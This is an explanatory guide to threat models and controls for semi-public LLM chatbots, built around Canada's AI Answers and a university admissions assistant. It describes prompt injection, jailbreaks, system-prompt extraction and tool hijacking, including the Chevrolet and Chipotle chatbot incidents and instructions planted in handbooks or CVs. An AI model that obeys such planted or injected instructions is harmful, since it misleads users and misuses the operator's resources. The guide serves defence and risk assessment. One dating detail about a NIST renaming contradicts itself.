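# Semi-public LLM applications with limited-sensitivity data: threat model and choice of controls

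## What counts as a medium-risk LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Organisations build applications by combining these models with ordinary software, such as a web page, a server, a stock of documents and some checks. Many of these applications are semi-public, meaning that people outside the operator's control can use them, either freely or after a light sign-up. A semi-public application is medium-risk if it holds little sensitive data and has little ability to act on anyone's behalf, because attackers can reach it easily but gain little from it.

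The Canadian federal government's chatbot, AI Answers, is a medium-risk LLM application, and Britain's GOV.UK Chat is similar. AI Answers uses pages on government websites to answer questions about federal programmes. The Government of Canada (2025) reported in a blog post, later updated, that visitors asked 7,851 questions in three trials between June 2025 and January 2026. For the third trial, a beta, departments put banners on 112 web pages inviting readers to try the chatbot. A notice on the page tells users that the answers are information and not official advice. The Government of Canada's *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca* puts the launch in the 2026–27 fiscal year.

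The other case is a general type of application, a university department's assistant that answers applicants' questions about courses and deadlines on a public page. Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*, a guide to classifying AI systems before deployment, lists admissions chatbots and question-and-answer bots for prospective students among its "external-facing" agents. The guide gives reputational, legal and regulatory exposure as the primary risk for these agents, whereas for assistants that individual staff use at their desks it gives data exfiltration, in which sensitive data leaves the institution.

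### One question, from browser to log

A screenshot in the Government of Canada's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026) shows a visitor asking, "How to apply for dental?" The question is incomplete and doesn't name a programme, but the answer points to the Canadian Dental Care Plan, advises the visitor to check the eligibility list first, and links to a government page. Most of the work needed to produce that answer happens outside the model.

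The browser does little more than send the visitor's text to the operator's server. A visitor can write a script that sends requests without the page, which bypasses any limit that exists only in the page. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a 2023 analysis by the security consultant GTKlondike, lists this kind of tampering, in which users may change settings such as reply length or the choice of model, among the weaknesses of LLM applications.

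AI Answers limits each conversation to three questions and restricts the length of each question. The team did this mainly for accuracy, because it found that longer conversations made the model rely more on its training data and less on government content. The three-question limit also gives an attacker fewer turns to gradually overcome the model's safeguards, although reloading the page starts a new conversation.

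A guardrail is a check on input or output that blocks unwanted content. Some guardrails match patterns and others are models, and both kinds make mistakes. AI Answers uses one of each for privacy. A program looks for details such as email addresses, postal codes and phone numbers, and an AI stage after it serves as a backup. In a demonstration in the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), the product manager, Gil Côté, types a name, a phone number and a request for help with a lost passport. The application blanks out the name and number and displays a message that it did not send the question to the AI service.

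The dental question contains nothing of the kind, so the server next assembles the text that the model will read. This text begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. AI Answers has general instructions and additional ones for ten institutions. They are written in ordinary prose, and staff can change them quickly. When the government announced its budget on 4 November 2025, the team added a prompt for Finance Canada within the hour.

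The server also fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Fan and Moraes, describing AgPal Chat, a chatbot from Canada's agriculture department, divide RAG into three steps: find the documents, add them to the model's input, and generate the answer. Many RAG applications search an index that the operator has prepared in advance, but AI Answers searches government websites and downloads the pages when the question arrives, because the pages change often. Any function that the application lets the model call is a tool. This could be a document search, an order lookup or a function that sends a message.

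Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* gives a typical template for the assembled text. It starts with an instruction to answer only from the documents below, followed by the word CONTEXT and the documents, then the word QUESTION and whatever the visitor typed. The server combines these into a single text and sends it to the model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the Canadian trials.

The model's draft then goes through output guardrails, which in AI Answers check for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and the visitor sees a short answer with one link. The Canadian team keeps English versions of the exchanges in a database for evaluation, and subject experts score a sample of them. Operators can easily forget this log when they describe how little data their application holds. Even if a chatbot uses only public pages, its log will contain whatever visitors tell it, and a filter for phone numbers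 and postal codes won't remove a description of someone's illness.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

The security problem starts with the single text in Cisco's template. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem by comparing it with an older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for years careless websites ran database commands that visitors typed into form fields. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which makes the database treat the visitor's text as a value to store or look up and never run it as a command.

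An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token. The system prompt, the retrieved page and the visitor's question all affect that prediction because they are all part of the preceding text. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to the system prompt or by marking off documents with special characters, but the model still does not process instructions and data separately. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes the root cause similarly: natural language serves at once as data, instruction, policy and evidence, and delimiters do not create a hard boundary between them.

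David C therefore calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges manages to manipulate. He argues that this fault can be fixed in ordinary software but may never go away in LLMs, so designers should assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong party and should limit the resulting harm. His argument is about what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't establish how often a particular attack works on a particular model, and that rate may be low.

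### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, a user's own input makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. An applicant might tell the department's assistant to forget about admissions and write a history essay. If the assistant complies, it does work outside its purpose at the operator's expense, which is called task hijacking.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, review or document, and those instructions change the model's behaviour when the application fetches the content. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it for interview. To do the same to AI Answers, an attacker would need to get text onto a government web page, because the application uses no other pages. Far more people could plant instructions for a chatbot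 that searches the open web.

The two attacks also tend to hurt different people. The output of a direct injection normally goes back to the person who typed it, but a planted instruction can reach a stranger who asked an innocent question. Harm to someone other than the sender of the malicious input is called cross-user harm.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its provider or operator meant it to refuse. The term describes the attacker's goal, whereas "injection" describes how untrusted text comes to act as an instruction. The history essay is an injection but not a jailbreak, because no provider forbids history essays. Someone can also jailbreak a model that has no developer instructions to override, for example by presenting a request for weapon-making advice as fiction. Many attacks are both, so Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as a possible subclass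 or goal of prompt injection. OWASP (2023), a non-profit that publishes widely used catalogues of software weaknesses, described direct injection as "jailbreaking" the system prompt in an early edition of its list of LLM risks, so older sources may not separate the two terms.

An attack can do more harm when the model has tools. In tool hijacking, the attacker makes the model call a tool with arguments the attacker chose. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an instruction to retrieve and share all customer records. If the tool can only search public web pages, the attacker can only make it run such a search.

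### The four properties

That last difference is the main one between a medium-risk application and a dangerous one. A deployment is medium-risk when its users are untrusted, its data is of limited sensitivity, it has little power to act, and its errors are recoverable.

Untrusted users are people whom the operator cannot vet and often cannot identify. A banner on a public page is meant to attract them, and requiring an email address to sign up changes little, because attackers can provide one too. The operator has to assume that some users will attack the application.

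Data has limited sensitivity if its disclosure would cause minor, recoverable harm, as with ordinary questions or a contact address. This must be true of the retrieved documents, the system prompt, the log and anything users volunteer. According to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*, a fact sheet from Canada's tax agency told users of a chatbot beta not to share names, addresses or social insurance numbers, because the beta was not designed to handle such information securely. A warning like this relies on users to keep sensitive data out. The filter in AI Answers is better because it enforces part of the same rule, though it can still fail.

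An application has little power to act if its model mostly produces text for someone to read. In his demonstration, Côté told AI Answers that he could not sign in to his account. It asked which account he meant and then directed him to the relevant page, which it could do without opening the account.

Recoverable errors are the least certain of the four conditions. In the third Canadian trial, reviewers checked a sample of 1,155 questions and measured accuracy at 96.7%, or about one wrong answer in thirty. Most wrong answers waste a few minutes of the reader's time. But Côté remarks that people who misunderstand an eligibility rule or a filing date on the existing website sometimes make costly mistakes, and a chatbot that misstates the same date can cause the same loss. The link under each answer helps only readers who open it. The problem is more serious for a department's admissions assistant,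 because an applicant who misses the deadline may have to wait a year.

When the limits on data, power and errors all hold, the application has bounded impact, meaning that the worst outcome is limited even if the model does everything an attacker asks. One can test for this by assuming that the attacker writes all of the model's output. In an application like AI Answers, such an attacker would get an embarrassing screenshot with government branding, some free computing and the contents of public pages.

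Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for agents, applications in which the model acts through tools. Under the rule, an agent should not run unsupervised if it can do all three of the following in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. A public advice chatbot processes untrustworthy input but has almost none of the other two capabilities, so it easily satisfies the rule. However, Meta notes that the rule does not cover misinformation in the agent's response. Misinformation is the most likely way for a chatbot that only gives advice to cause harm, so recoverable errors need to be a separate property.

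### A drafting tool below, a payment agent above

CANChat, a chatbot from Shared Services Canada, the federal government's IT department, helps public servants brainstorm and draft. It is at the low end of the risk range because its users are employees and a person can correct a bad draft before it is used. An agent that can read a customer's account and move money is at the high end. Meta describes a hypothetical travel assistant of this kind, which reads the open web, holds the user's private details, and books and pays for trips. Meta would allow this only if a human confirms each action.

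| | Staff-only drafting tool | Public advice chatbot | Agent with account and payment access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Employees the operator knows | Anyone | Customers, plus whoever wrote the content it reads |
| Data | Work material, sometimes sensitive | Public pages and users' questions | Private account records |
| Power to act | Produces drafts | Searches, reads and links | Changes records, spends money |
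| Errors | A colleague can catch them before use | Mostly recoverable if the user checks | Some are irreversible |

The staff tool belongs below the public chatbot because strangers cannot reach it, though its risk is not lower on every row. Employees may paste in material far more sensitive than anything on a public website, which is presumably why Stanford puts data loss first for such assistants.

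Operators can keep an application at medium risk by choosing which functions require users to sign in. The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* describes a public chatbot that answers general tax questions, while live human agents are available only inside the taxpayer's signed-in account. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend a similar split for finance, separating the generation of advice from the authority to make transactions. An application can easily move out of the medium-risk category by accident. If a department gives its admissions assistant a tool that looks up the status of an application, the assistant now reads private records, even though its page, users and model haven't changed.

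### A label for the application, on nobody's official scale

"Medium risk" thus describes the whole application and not the model inside it. Teaching slides from George Washington University define an AI application as the model call together with the software around it, including retrieval, tools, logs and the people involved. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write a deployment as a tuple:

$$S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)$$

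Here $M$ is the model, $C$ the software that builds the prompt, $D$ the data it can reach, $T$ the tools, $A$ the authority that the operator has delegated and $H$ the human oversight. They then express priority as $R = f(E, F, I, D, O)$, a function of exposure, feasibility for the attacker, impact, maturity of the defences ($D$ no longer means data) and observability, meaning how well the operator can reconstruct an incident. They do not specify $f$, so the expression works as a checklist but yields no score. It also shows that the model plays only a small part. The published diagram of AI Answers shows models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as interchangeable parts. Swapping one for another may change how often an attack succeeds, but not who can reach the application or what the application can access.

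No single body defines "medium risk" for LLM applications. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give a public chatbot without tools a typical priority of "medium", and a RAG assistant over private company documents "high". Stanford lists customer service chatbots in its "moderate" tier, but defines that tier by access to internal business data and limited use of tools. The University of Alaska's *AI Tool Guidance* (2025) applies "medium risk" to classes of data, including internal-use data, and rates each AI tool separately for each class. For internal-use data, it rates Anthology's Blackboard AI as low risk and the free version of GitHub Copilot as high. Official impact levels use their own criteria. An operator who writes "medium risk" in a review should say whose scale they are using and which of the four properties the application has.

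## Who attacks, what they can reach, and what limits the damage

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they could reach and what harm would follow. An operator can write most of it before choosing a language model, because the answers depend mainly on the software around the model. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, derives threats this way, from the type of application and from design choices such as where prompts come from, which resources the model can reach and whether it shares infrastructure with other systems.

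### Attackers and their motives

Many people who attack a public chatbot are merely curious. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of about 900 chatbot users, 191 people (21.1%) gave exactly one reason for having tried jailbreaking, and others gave several. Testing the chatbot's limits, entertainment and wanting specific information were about equally common reasons. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack LLMs, found that most did it in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun or from concern about the technology. They need only the chat box and some free time. If a department's 2,000 users resembled the survey's participants, more than 400 would have tried jailbreaking a chatbot before, though the survey doesn't show how many would try it on the department's chatbot.

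Other attackers want an audience. In December 2023, several people posted what they got from a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot. Boing Boing's *It's easy to trick Chevrolet's stupid AI chatbot* (2023) collected the results, including a car at an absurd price, an agreement to sell a Tesla and fan fiction about a racing driver. Someone who wants a screenshot can try as often as the application allows and needs to succeed only once, so a safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 merely delays them.

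People who want free computing put in more work. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that Maksim Soltan, a developer, worked out the protocol behind the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, and that Rob Dezendorf then connected the chatbot to a coding program. Dezendorf meant it as a joke about the price of AI coding tools, but he also published instructions for doing the same to the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. Chipotle soon blocked this use of its chatbot. Working out the protocol takes skill, but copying the published code takes very little. Small sites attract such people too. *Your Search Button Powers my Smart Home*, a personal blog post, describes a chatbot that answered questions about one man's résumé and was trivial to call from a terminal.

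Sources disagree about how much this costs the operator. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, estimated in an article reposted on longform.social that an ordinary support exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request more than 2,000, which makes the coding request roughly ten times as expensive. At that ratio, the bill would rise by 45% if 5% of conversations were coding requests. A law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed thought that Chipotle's costs were not meaningfully affected. Both could be right, since a restaurant chain can absorb a cost that would end a department's pilot. *LLM Prompt Injection*, a practitioner's guide for developers, mentions stories of losses as high as $25,000 but gives no details.

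Fraudsters want money, or something they can turn into money, such as a refund, personal records or a page on a trusted domain to which they can send victims. They will spend days on an attack that pays. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple model of their choice:

$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per exploit}) \times (\text{people affected}) - (\text{cost of finding and building the exploit})$$

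The cost of an exploit hardly depends on how many people use the software, so attacking popular programs is more profitable. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if an exploit costs even $1,000, an attacker needs at least several thousand potential victims before expecting any profit. A departmental chatbot with 2,000 users has too few for an attacker to expect a profit at that cost.

Automated scanners are programs that try known weaknesses at every internet address they can find. They mostly look for an unpatched library, an exposed administration page or a password left in public code, rather than targeting the chat box. Scanning another target takes almost no extra effort, so attackers have no reason to skip a small one. Moia and colleagues stress that LLM applications inherit all the flaws of ordinary software, and point to a fault in an open-source component that exposed ChatGPT users'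 names, email addresses and payment addresses.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers by access instead of motive. Operators can do little about motives, but they decide how much access each person has. The attacker with the least access can only type prompts and read replies. An "adaptive query adversary" sends many prompts and adjusts them to the responses. An "external-content adversary" controls a page or document that the application will read, and an insider can open the logs or change the settings.

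### What remains if the model obeys completely

The test for bounded impact, which assumes that the model obeys the attacker completely, has an official basis in David C's post. When a system calls tools on the strength of a model's output, he writes, prompt injection can do whatever harm could follow from "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs". (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) To apply the test, the operator imagines that the attacker has taken the model's place, reading all its input and writing all its output, and then answers four questions from the design:

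1. What text does the server give the model? The attacker has now read all of it, including the system prompt and every document that the server fetched.
2. Which tools can the model call, and which arguments will the server accept?
3. Where does the output go, and does any program act on it or display it as something other than plain text?
4. How many requests can one person send, and how long can each reply be?

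If a shop's chatbot looks up orders by a number the model supplies, and the server accepts any number, an attacker can read every customer's orders. The attacker can read only their own orders if the server instead takes the customer's identity from the signed-in session and returns only that customer's orders. Both versions may use the same model, prompt and tool description. David C relays a rule by Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, which leads to the second design.

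Only limits that hold whatever the model writes count towards the bound on damage. The only limit the blogger found on the length of the résumé chatbot's replies was a sentence in the system prompt asking for short answers, which doesn't count. A guardrail that is itself a model doesn't count either, because an attacker may fool both models. These measures make attacks rarer, but they don't reduce the worst-case damage.

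Hashemi Natanzi and Tang judge that a leaked system prompt may matter little if it contains only general guidance on behaviour, but that the leak is a real breach if the prompt contains passwords or private data. They advise developers to assume that users may recover the prompt.

The test can mislead when the surrounding software doesn't work as designed, as happened in the ChatGPT fault. It can also miss harm that requires neither tools nor data. *LLM Prompt Injection* says that a security risk requires both untrusted input and a function worth abusing, but notes that deception requires only untrusted input.

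### Who believes the false answer

Suppose an attacker gets the department's assistant to say that the application deadline is 31 August when it is 30 June. The false date appears on the attacker's own screen, and he knows it is false. He could have produced the same picture by editing the page in his browser. Nobody is harmed until the answer reaches someone who believes it or suffers from it, so a threat model has to trace how it could reach such a person.

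The most obvious way to cause harm is to publish the application's answers. A screenshot of an offensive answer harms the operator's reputation, and one of a false deadline could mislead applicants who see it on social media. A forged screenshot would do the same harm, but a journalist can confirm a genuine one by repeating the prompt.

Some chatbots give each conversation its own web address for sharing. An attacker can produce a false answer and circulate the link, which is more persuasive than a screenshot because the reader sees the answer under the university's domain and logo. In a related design, the link contains a question that the application submits as soon as the page opens, so the attacker's prompt runs in the victim's session. Both are convenience features that the operator can leave out.

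An attacker can also poison content that many users share. Instructions planted in a review, forum post or editable page can affect everyone whose question causes the application to fetch it. A poisoned reply can also reach other users if the server saves it and reuses it for similar questions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe memory contamination between users, in which material from one person's session persists and influences another's.

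Staff who read transcripts are an easily overlooked target. David C gives the example of an applicant who misleads a recruiter with hidden text in a CV. A chat log can mislead an employee in a similar way if they ask another model to summarise the week's questions, because instructions in a question can distort the summary. *LLM Prompt Injection* counts logs and users' queries as external input for this reason. The log can also carry an older attack, cross-site scripting (XSS), in which someone gets a program to run in another person's browser on a site that person trusts. If the page that displays transcripts treats a visitor's question as code, the code runs with the employee's permissions. When grading flaws in browser extensions, Carlini and colleagues rated XSS as high severity if it reaches another user and medium if it affects only the person who triggers it.

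Finally, someone may treat the output as a commitment. Here the attacker benefits from an answer in his own session, but only if the operator honours it. Boing Boing warned readers in its headline not to expect the car dealer to do so. Someone who obtained a promise by trickery presumably has a weaker claim than someone who asked an honest question and relied on the reply. Staff may be unable to tell these cases apart from the last message alone, so keeping the full transcript protects both the operator and the honest user.

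### The department's assistant, attack by attack

Suppose the university department's assistant has 2,000 users a month, most of them applicants. It searches a public handbook and can't write to anything. The server keeps questions for 30 days, and an administrator reads a sample each week. In the notation of Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, the model $M$ is a commercial one, the context $C$ combines a system prompt, passages from the handbook and the applicant's question, and the reachable data $D$ is the handbook. The only tool in $T$ is a search function, the assistant has no delegated authority $A$, and the oversight $H$ is the administrator. The stored questions are not part of $D$, because no tool lets the model read them.

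If the model follows every instruction an attacker gives it, the attacker gets the system prompt, passages that anyone can already read, any text they want on their own screen, and as much computing as the server allows. The table also includes attacks on the surrounding software and the routes to other people. Its likelihoods are rough judgements based on motive and effort, not measured rates.

| Attack | Likelihood over a year | Worst outcome | Person harmed |
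|---|---|---|---|
| A curious user gets off-topic or rude text | Almost certain | The user sees it | Nobody |
| A user extracts the system prompt | Likely | The department's instructions become public | Nobody, if they hold no secrets |
| A user posts an embarrassing screenshot | Possible | Press interest, and the department takes the page down | The department |
| A script uses the assistant for coding | Possible; likely if someone publishes instructions | The month's budget runs out | The department, and applicants who lose the service |
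| An applicant obtains a false promise of a fee waiver | Possible | A dispute, or staff honour it by mistake | The department |
| Someone plants instructions in the handbook | Unlikely | Applicants receive a false deadline | Applicants, who may lose a year |
| A question runs code in the transcript viewer | Unlikely | The attacker acts as the administrator | The administrator, and anyone whose records that account can open |
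| Someone steals the log | Unlikely | A month of questions becomes public | Applicants who typed private facts |

If each user asks three questions a month, the assistant answers 6,000 questions. At Kale's figure of 300 tokens each, and ignoring the handbook passages, that is 1.8 million tokens. If the coding script sends one 2,000-token request every ten seconds, it uses about 17 million tokens a day, more than nine times the ordinary traffic for the whole month. A cap on total spending limits the bill, but the script can then use up the allowance and shut out applicants. The department therefore needs limits on each user as well as on the total.

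Planting text in the handbook is more harmful but much harder, because the attacker needs an account that can edit the handbook. Someone with such an account could change the deadline on the public page without using the chatbot. The chatbot can make the attack harder to notice, though, because text that is invisible to human readers can still reach the model, and staff who check the page may see nothing wrong.

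The table leaves out accidental wrong answers. If the assistant were as accurate as AI Answers was in the third Canadian trial, it would give about 200 wrong answers a month to 6,000 questions. Some would probably be about deadlines, and the people who received them would have no reason to doubt them. These errors probably harm applicants more than all the attackers combined, so the department should spend at least as much effort on accuracy as on stopping jailbreaks.

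### What a priority score cannot measure

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang express priority as $R = f(E, F, I, D, O)$. Exposure $E$ depends on how many users, documents, tools and channels can reach the system. Feasibility $F$ covers the knowledge, access and money an attack requires and how easily someone can repeat it. Impact $I$ includes legal and reputational harm as well as loss of privacy. Defence maturity $D$ is higher for tested limits that don't rely on the model. The department's assistant has high exposure, high feasibility and low impact, and its observability $O$ is fair because the administrator can access the log.

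Without a formula for $f$, these ratings don't determine a rank. If we rate exposure and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, a public chatbot with exposure 5 and impact 1 gets the same score as a payment agent with exposure 1 and impact 5. The chatbot will have frequent trivial incidents, while the agent may have one disastrous incident in ten years. The score doesn't show this difference, which matters most for choosing controls, or who bears the harm. $I$ includes both embarrassment for the university and a lost year for an applicant, and the department may be tempted to give the embarrassment more weight.

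Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, avoid part of this problem by scoring whole attack paths. They divide each path into preconditions, execution and impact, and tie the impact to the attacker's goal instead of to a single flaw. In their healthcare example, an attacker who wants patient records must gain control of the prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone's traffic, before injecting instructions. The same division separates two injection attacks on the department's assistant. An attacker who wants a screenshot only has to open the page, while one who wants an applicant to miss the deadline first needs a way to reach that applicant, such as the right to edit the handbook.

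Treating injection as one flaw would give both the same score. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite Bahar and Wazan's finding that scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual severity scale for software flaws, vary too little from one LLM attack to another. Nagaraja and Bahsi still use that system to estimate how easily an attacker can complete each path, but their method can score only the paths an analyst has thought of.

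### How the bound fails

The label "bounded" applies to a design at one moment and depends on assumptions about data, credentials and features. Those assumptions can be wrong from the start or become wrong later.

Operators usually judge sensitivity one record at a time, but a thief takes the whole log, and records that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Carlini and colleagues tested how much a model could extract from half a million emails of 150 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its reports correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, for $60 to $100. Another model read everything one employee had sent or received and correctly inferred that he was having an affair, based on messages about groceries and errands with one woman and flirtatious messages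 with another. Processing the whole collection that way would have cost several thousand dollars at the time. Old office email reveals more than admissions questions do, but the method would work on any text that lets a reader connect one person's messages.

Another assumption is that users type only what the application needs. Many participants in the *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* survey said that they avoided sharing sensitive information or removed it first. That is reassuring about most users, but the bound depends on the exceptions. An applicant may explain that she missed an exam because of chemotherapy, or ask how a criminal conviction affects admission. If one user in a thousand does something like this, the chance that a group of 2,000 includes at least one is

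$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%.$$

If one user in fifty does it, the expected number is 40. The department should therefore assume that its log contains sensitive facts, even though it never asks for any. Deleting questions after 30 days limits how many of these facts accumulate, but not how serious each one is.

Shared credentials can break the limit on damage without any change to the chatbot. A server needs a key to call the model's provider and often an account to read documents. If the department's assistant shares its key with other university applications, someone who exhausts the key's quota stops them all. If the account that fetches handbook pages can also open student records, those records are safe only as long as the search function never retrieves them. The operator should apply the full-obedience test to everything the credential permits, including actions the tool was never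 meant to take.

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a case that shows how far a credential can extend an attack. In a repository supporting a key digital service, an outsider could make an automated process run code by putting it in a specially structured comment on a proposed code change. The process held access tokens, so the outsider might then have taken control of the wider repository. The department has fixed the flaw, and no one found evidence that an attacker had used it. Outsiders could enter text in the comment box, as they can in a public assistant's chat box, and the danger came from the permissions behind it.

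New features also change what an attacker can do. If the assistant gains a memory that spans conversations, the department must ensure that one applicant's text can never enter another's session. If it gains a button that emails the answer to the user, and the model supplies the address, an attacker can send any message to anyone from the university's mail server. Each addition looks minor to users, but Meta's support chatbot, which could trigger password resets, shows how serious a single tool can be. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) argued that the software should have sent reset messages only to an address already on file, and that the model should never have had access to the reset tokens. Either rule would hold however thoroughly someone had manipulated the model.

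### Whether small applications still escape attention

Carlini and colleagues' main argument is that LLMs will reduce the cost of finding and building an exploit, the last term in their model, until flaws in little-used software are worth finding. Operators of small applications often assume that nobody will bother to attack them, but for fraudsters that assumption depends on this cost staying high.

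To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave a model the source code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported possible flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. The run cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw. With 2,000 potential victims, that is less than five cents per victim, compared with 50 cents for an exploit that costs $1,000. These figures understate an attacker's costs because they leave out the hours that people spent checking reports and would have to spend building working attacks. In May 2025, the researchers still considered the method too expensive for criminals.

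Evidence from 2026 suggests that searching code for vulnerabilities has become practical at scale. In the UK Government's exercise, teams from nine organisations used recent frontier models to scan public government code for a month. They spent £13,000 on tokens and recorded 407 findings, about £32 each, including critical weaknesses that allowed people to bypass authentication or run their own code. The teams already knew about some of these and had other protections in place. Human experts still had to check the results and could not keep up with the models. Checking is a heavier burden for defenders than for attackers. Carlini and colleagues point out that if one exploit in ten fails because the model imagined the flaw, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value.

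Criminals would also need a cheap way to profit from each small victim. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which an LLM runs an entire extortion attack for about $0.70, from examining the victim's files to writing a personalized ransom note. It argues that such automation makes it worthwhile to attack smaller victims whom gangs used to ignore. A prototype shows only that the attack is technically possible, so it is weaker evidence than a record of criminals making money from it.

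The department's assistant may be harder to attack than the targets in these experiments. Both searches had access to source code, whereas a department's server code is normally private and an outsider would have to probe it through the network. This protection is partial, because the server probably runs open-source components that anyone can study. Defenders can use the same models, as the British teams did, and the government reports that those teams fixed every critical weakness. A department without a security team may do worse. When Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the extensions' developers, only one replied and fixed the problem.

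The department should therefore stop counting its small size as protection. In the table, theft of the log and an attack through the transcript viewer should move from "unlikely" towards "possible". Low impact is more reliable protection, because automated searching makes an attack easier without putting anything more valuable on the server. A thief would make little money from a month of admissions questions, although the few applicants who had typed something private could still suffer badly. If the server also held a password to the student records system, an attacker would gain far more from the same automated search.

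## How standards and vulnerability programmes grade these attacks

After working out what an attacker could do, an operator has to decide how much each outcome matters. Standards bodies, cloud providers and software companies have published schemes for this. The schemes are based on expert judgement rather than measurements, and they serve particular purposes, such as helping a government choose safeguards for thousands of systems or helping a software company decide which bug reports to fix first. The reasoning behind their grades may therefore not suit a public chatbot.

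### Grading the department's assistant under FIPS 199

US federal agencies categorise their information systems by the harm that a compromise would cause. They follow FIPS 199, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) titled *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004). An agency considers three kinds of loss: loss of confidentiality, when someone discloses information without authorisation; loss of integrity, when someone modifies or destroys it without authorisation; and loss of availability, when people can't reach or use it.

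NIST sets three levels of impact for each loss. Impact is low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Minor harm to a person is low, significant harm is moderate, and a threat to life is high. The agency writes the result as a security category:

$$SC = \{(\text{confidentiality}, c),\ (\text{integrity}, i),\ (\text{availability}, a)\}$$

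The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall level, which determines the minimum set of controls.

FIPS 199 doesn't bind most university departments, but the admissions assistant with 2,000 users a month is a useful test case for it. The assistant's availability rating is low because applicants can read the handbook themselves if it fails. Confidentiality is low for the handbook, which is public, and for a system prompt without secrets. It is also low for ordinary questions in the log, but an applicant's account of an illness or a criminal conviction could cause significant harm if it became public. A system takes the highest rating of any type of information it holds, so a few such messages could raise its confidentiality rating to moderate. This example assumes the department removes them reliably enough to justify a low rating.

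The overall level then depends on integrity. If someone changes a deadline in the handbook, an applicant may lose a year, which is significant harm and therefore moderate. The standard's own example of public information on a web server also has moderate integrity, even though confidentiality doesn't apply to it. The department's category is therefore:

$$SC = \{(\text{confidentiality}, \text{low}),\ (\text{integrity}, \text{moderate}),\ (\text{availability}, \text{low})\}$$

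The assistant is moderate overall, and the reason is that someone might believe a false date.

This reasoning works when an attacker edits the handbook. It is less clear that it works when an injected instruction changes one answer and leaves the handbook alone. NIST defines integrity as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", so the department would have to treat each answer as information that it publishes. If the model gets the date wrong without any attack, the applicant loses the same year as in the other two cases, but there is no security breach to rate because nobody has modified anything without authorisation.

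FIPS 199 also leaves out likelihood. The assistant would get the same category if only staff could reach it, as long as the possible harm stayed the same. A payment agent would get a higher category only because its misuse would do more damage.

### OWASP, NIST and AWS

OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications contains ten risks, starting with prompt injection. Four others matter particularly to semi-public applications: excessive agency (more tools or permissions than the task needs), system prompt leakage, misinformation, and unbounded consumption, which includes running up the operator's bill. The list is useful for checking that a review hasn't missed a type of attack. However, it is the same for a chatbot that searches a public handbook and an agent that moves money, so the operator has to work out which risks matter.

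NIST is developing something closer to a set of requirements, in the form of overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can also modify a control or add guidance. The project covers five use cases: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Older references use the acronym COSAiS because NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name in October 2026, as NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) records.

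A public chatbot would need the assistant overlay, but the most detailed text so far concerns predictive AI. In an annotated outline for the predictive AI overlay, NIST (2026) distinguishes models that an organisation runs itself from those a third party hosts, and proprietary data from public-facing input. One of its examples is software that screens job applicants' CVs, which strangers write. The outline lists controls that would also suit a chatbot, such as least privilege, denial-of-service protection, and output filtering. NIST plans a separate volume on generative AI and intends to finish the series in 2027, if resources allow.

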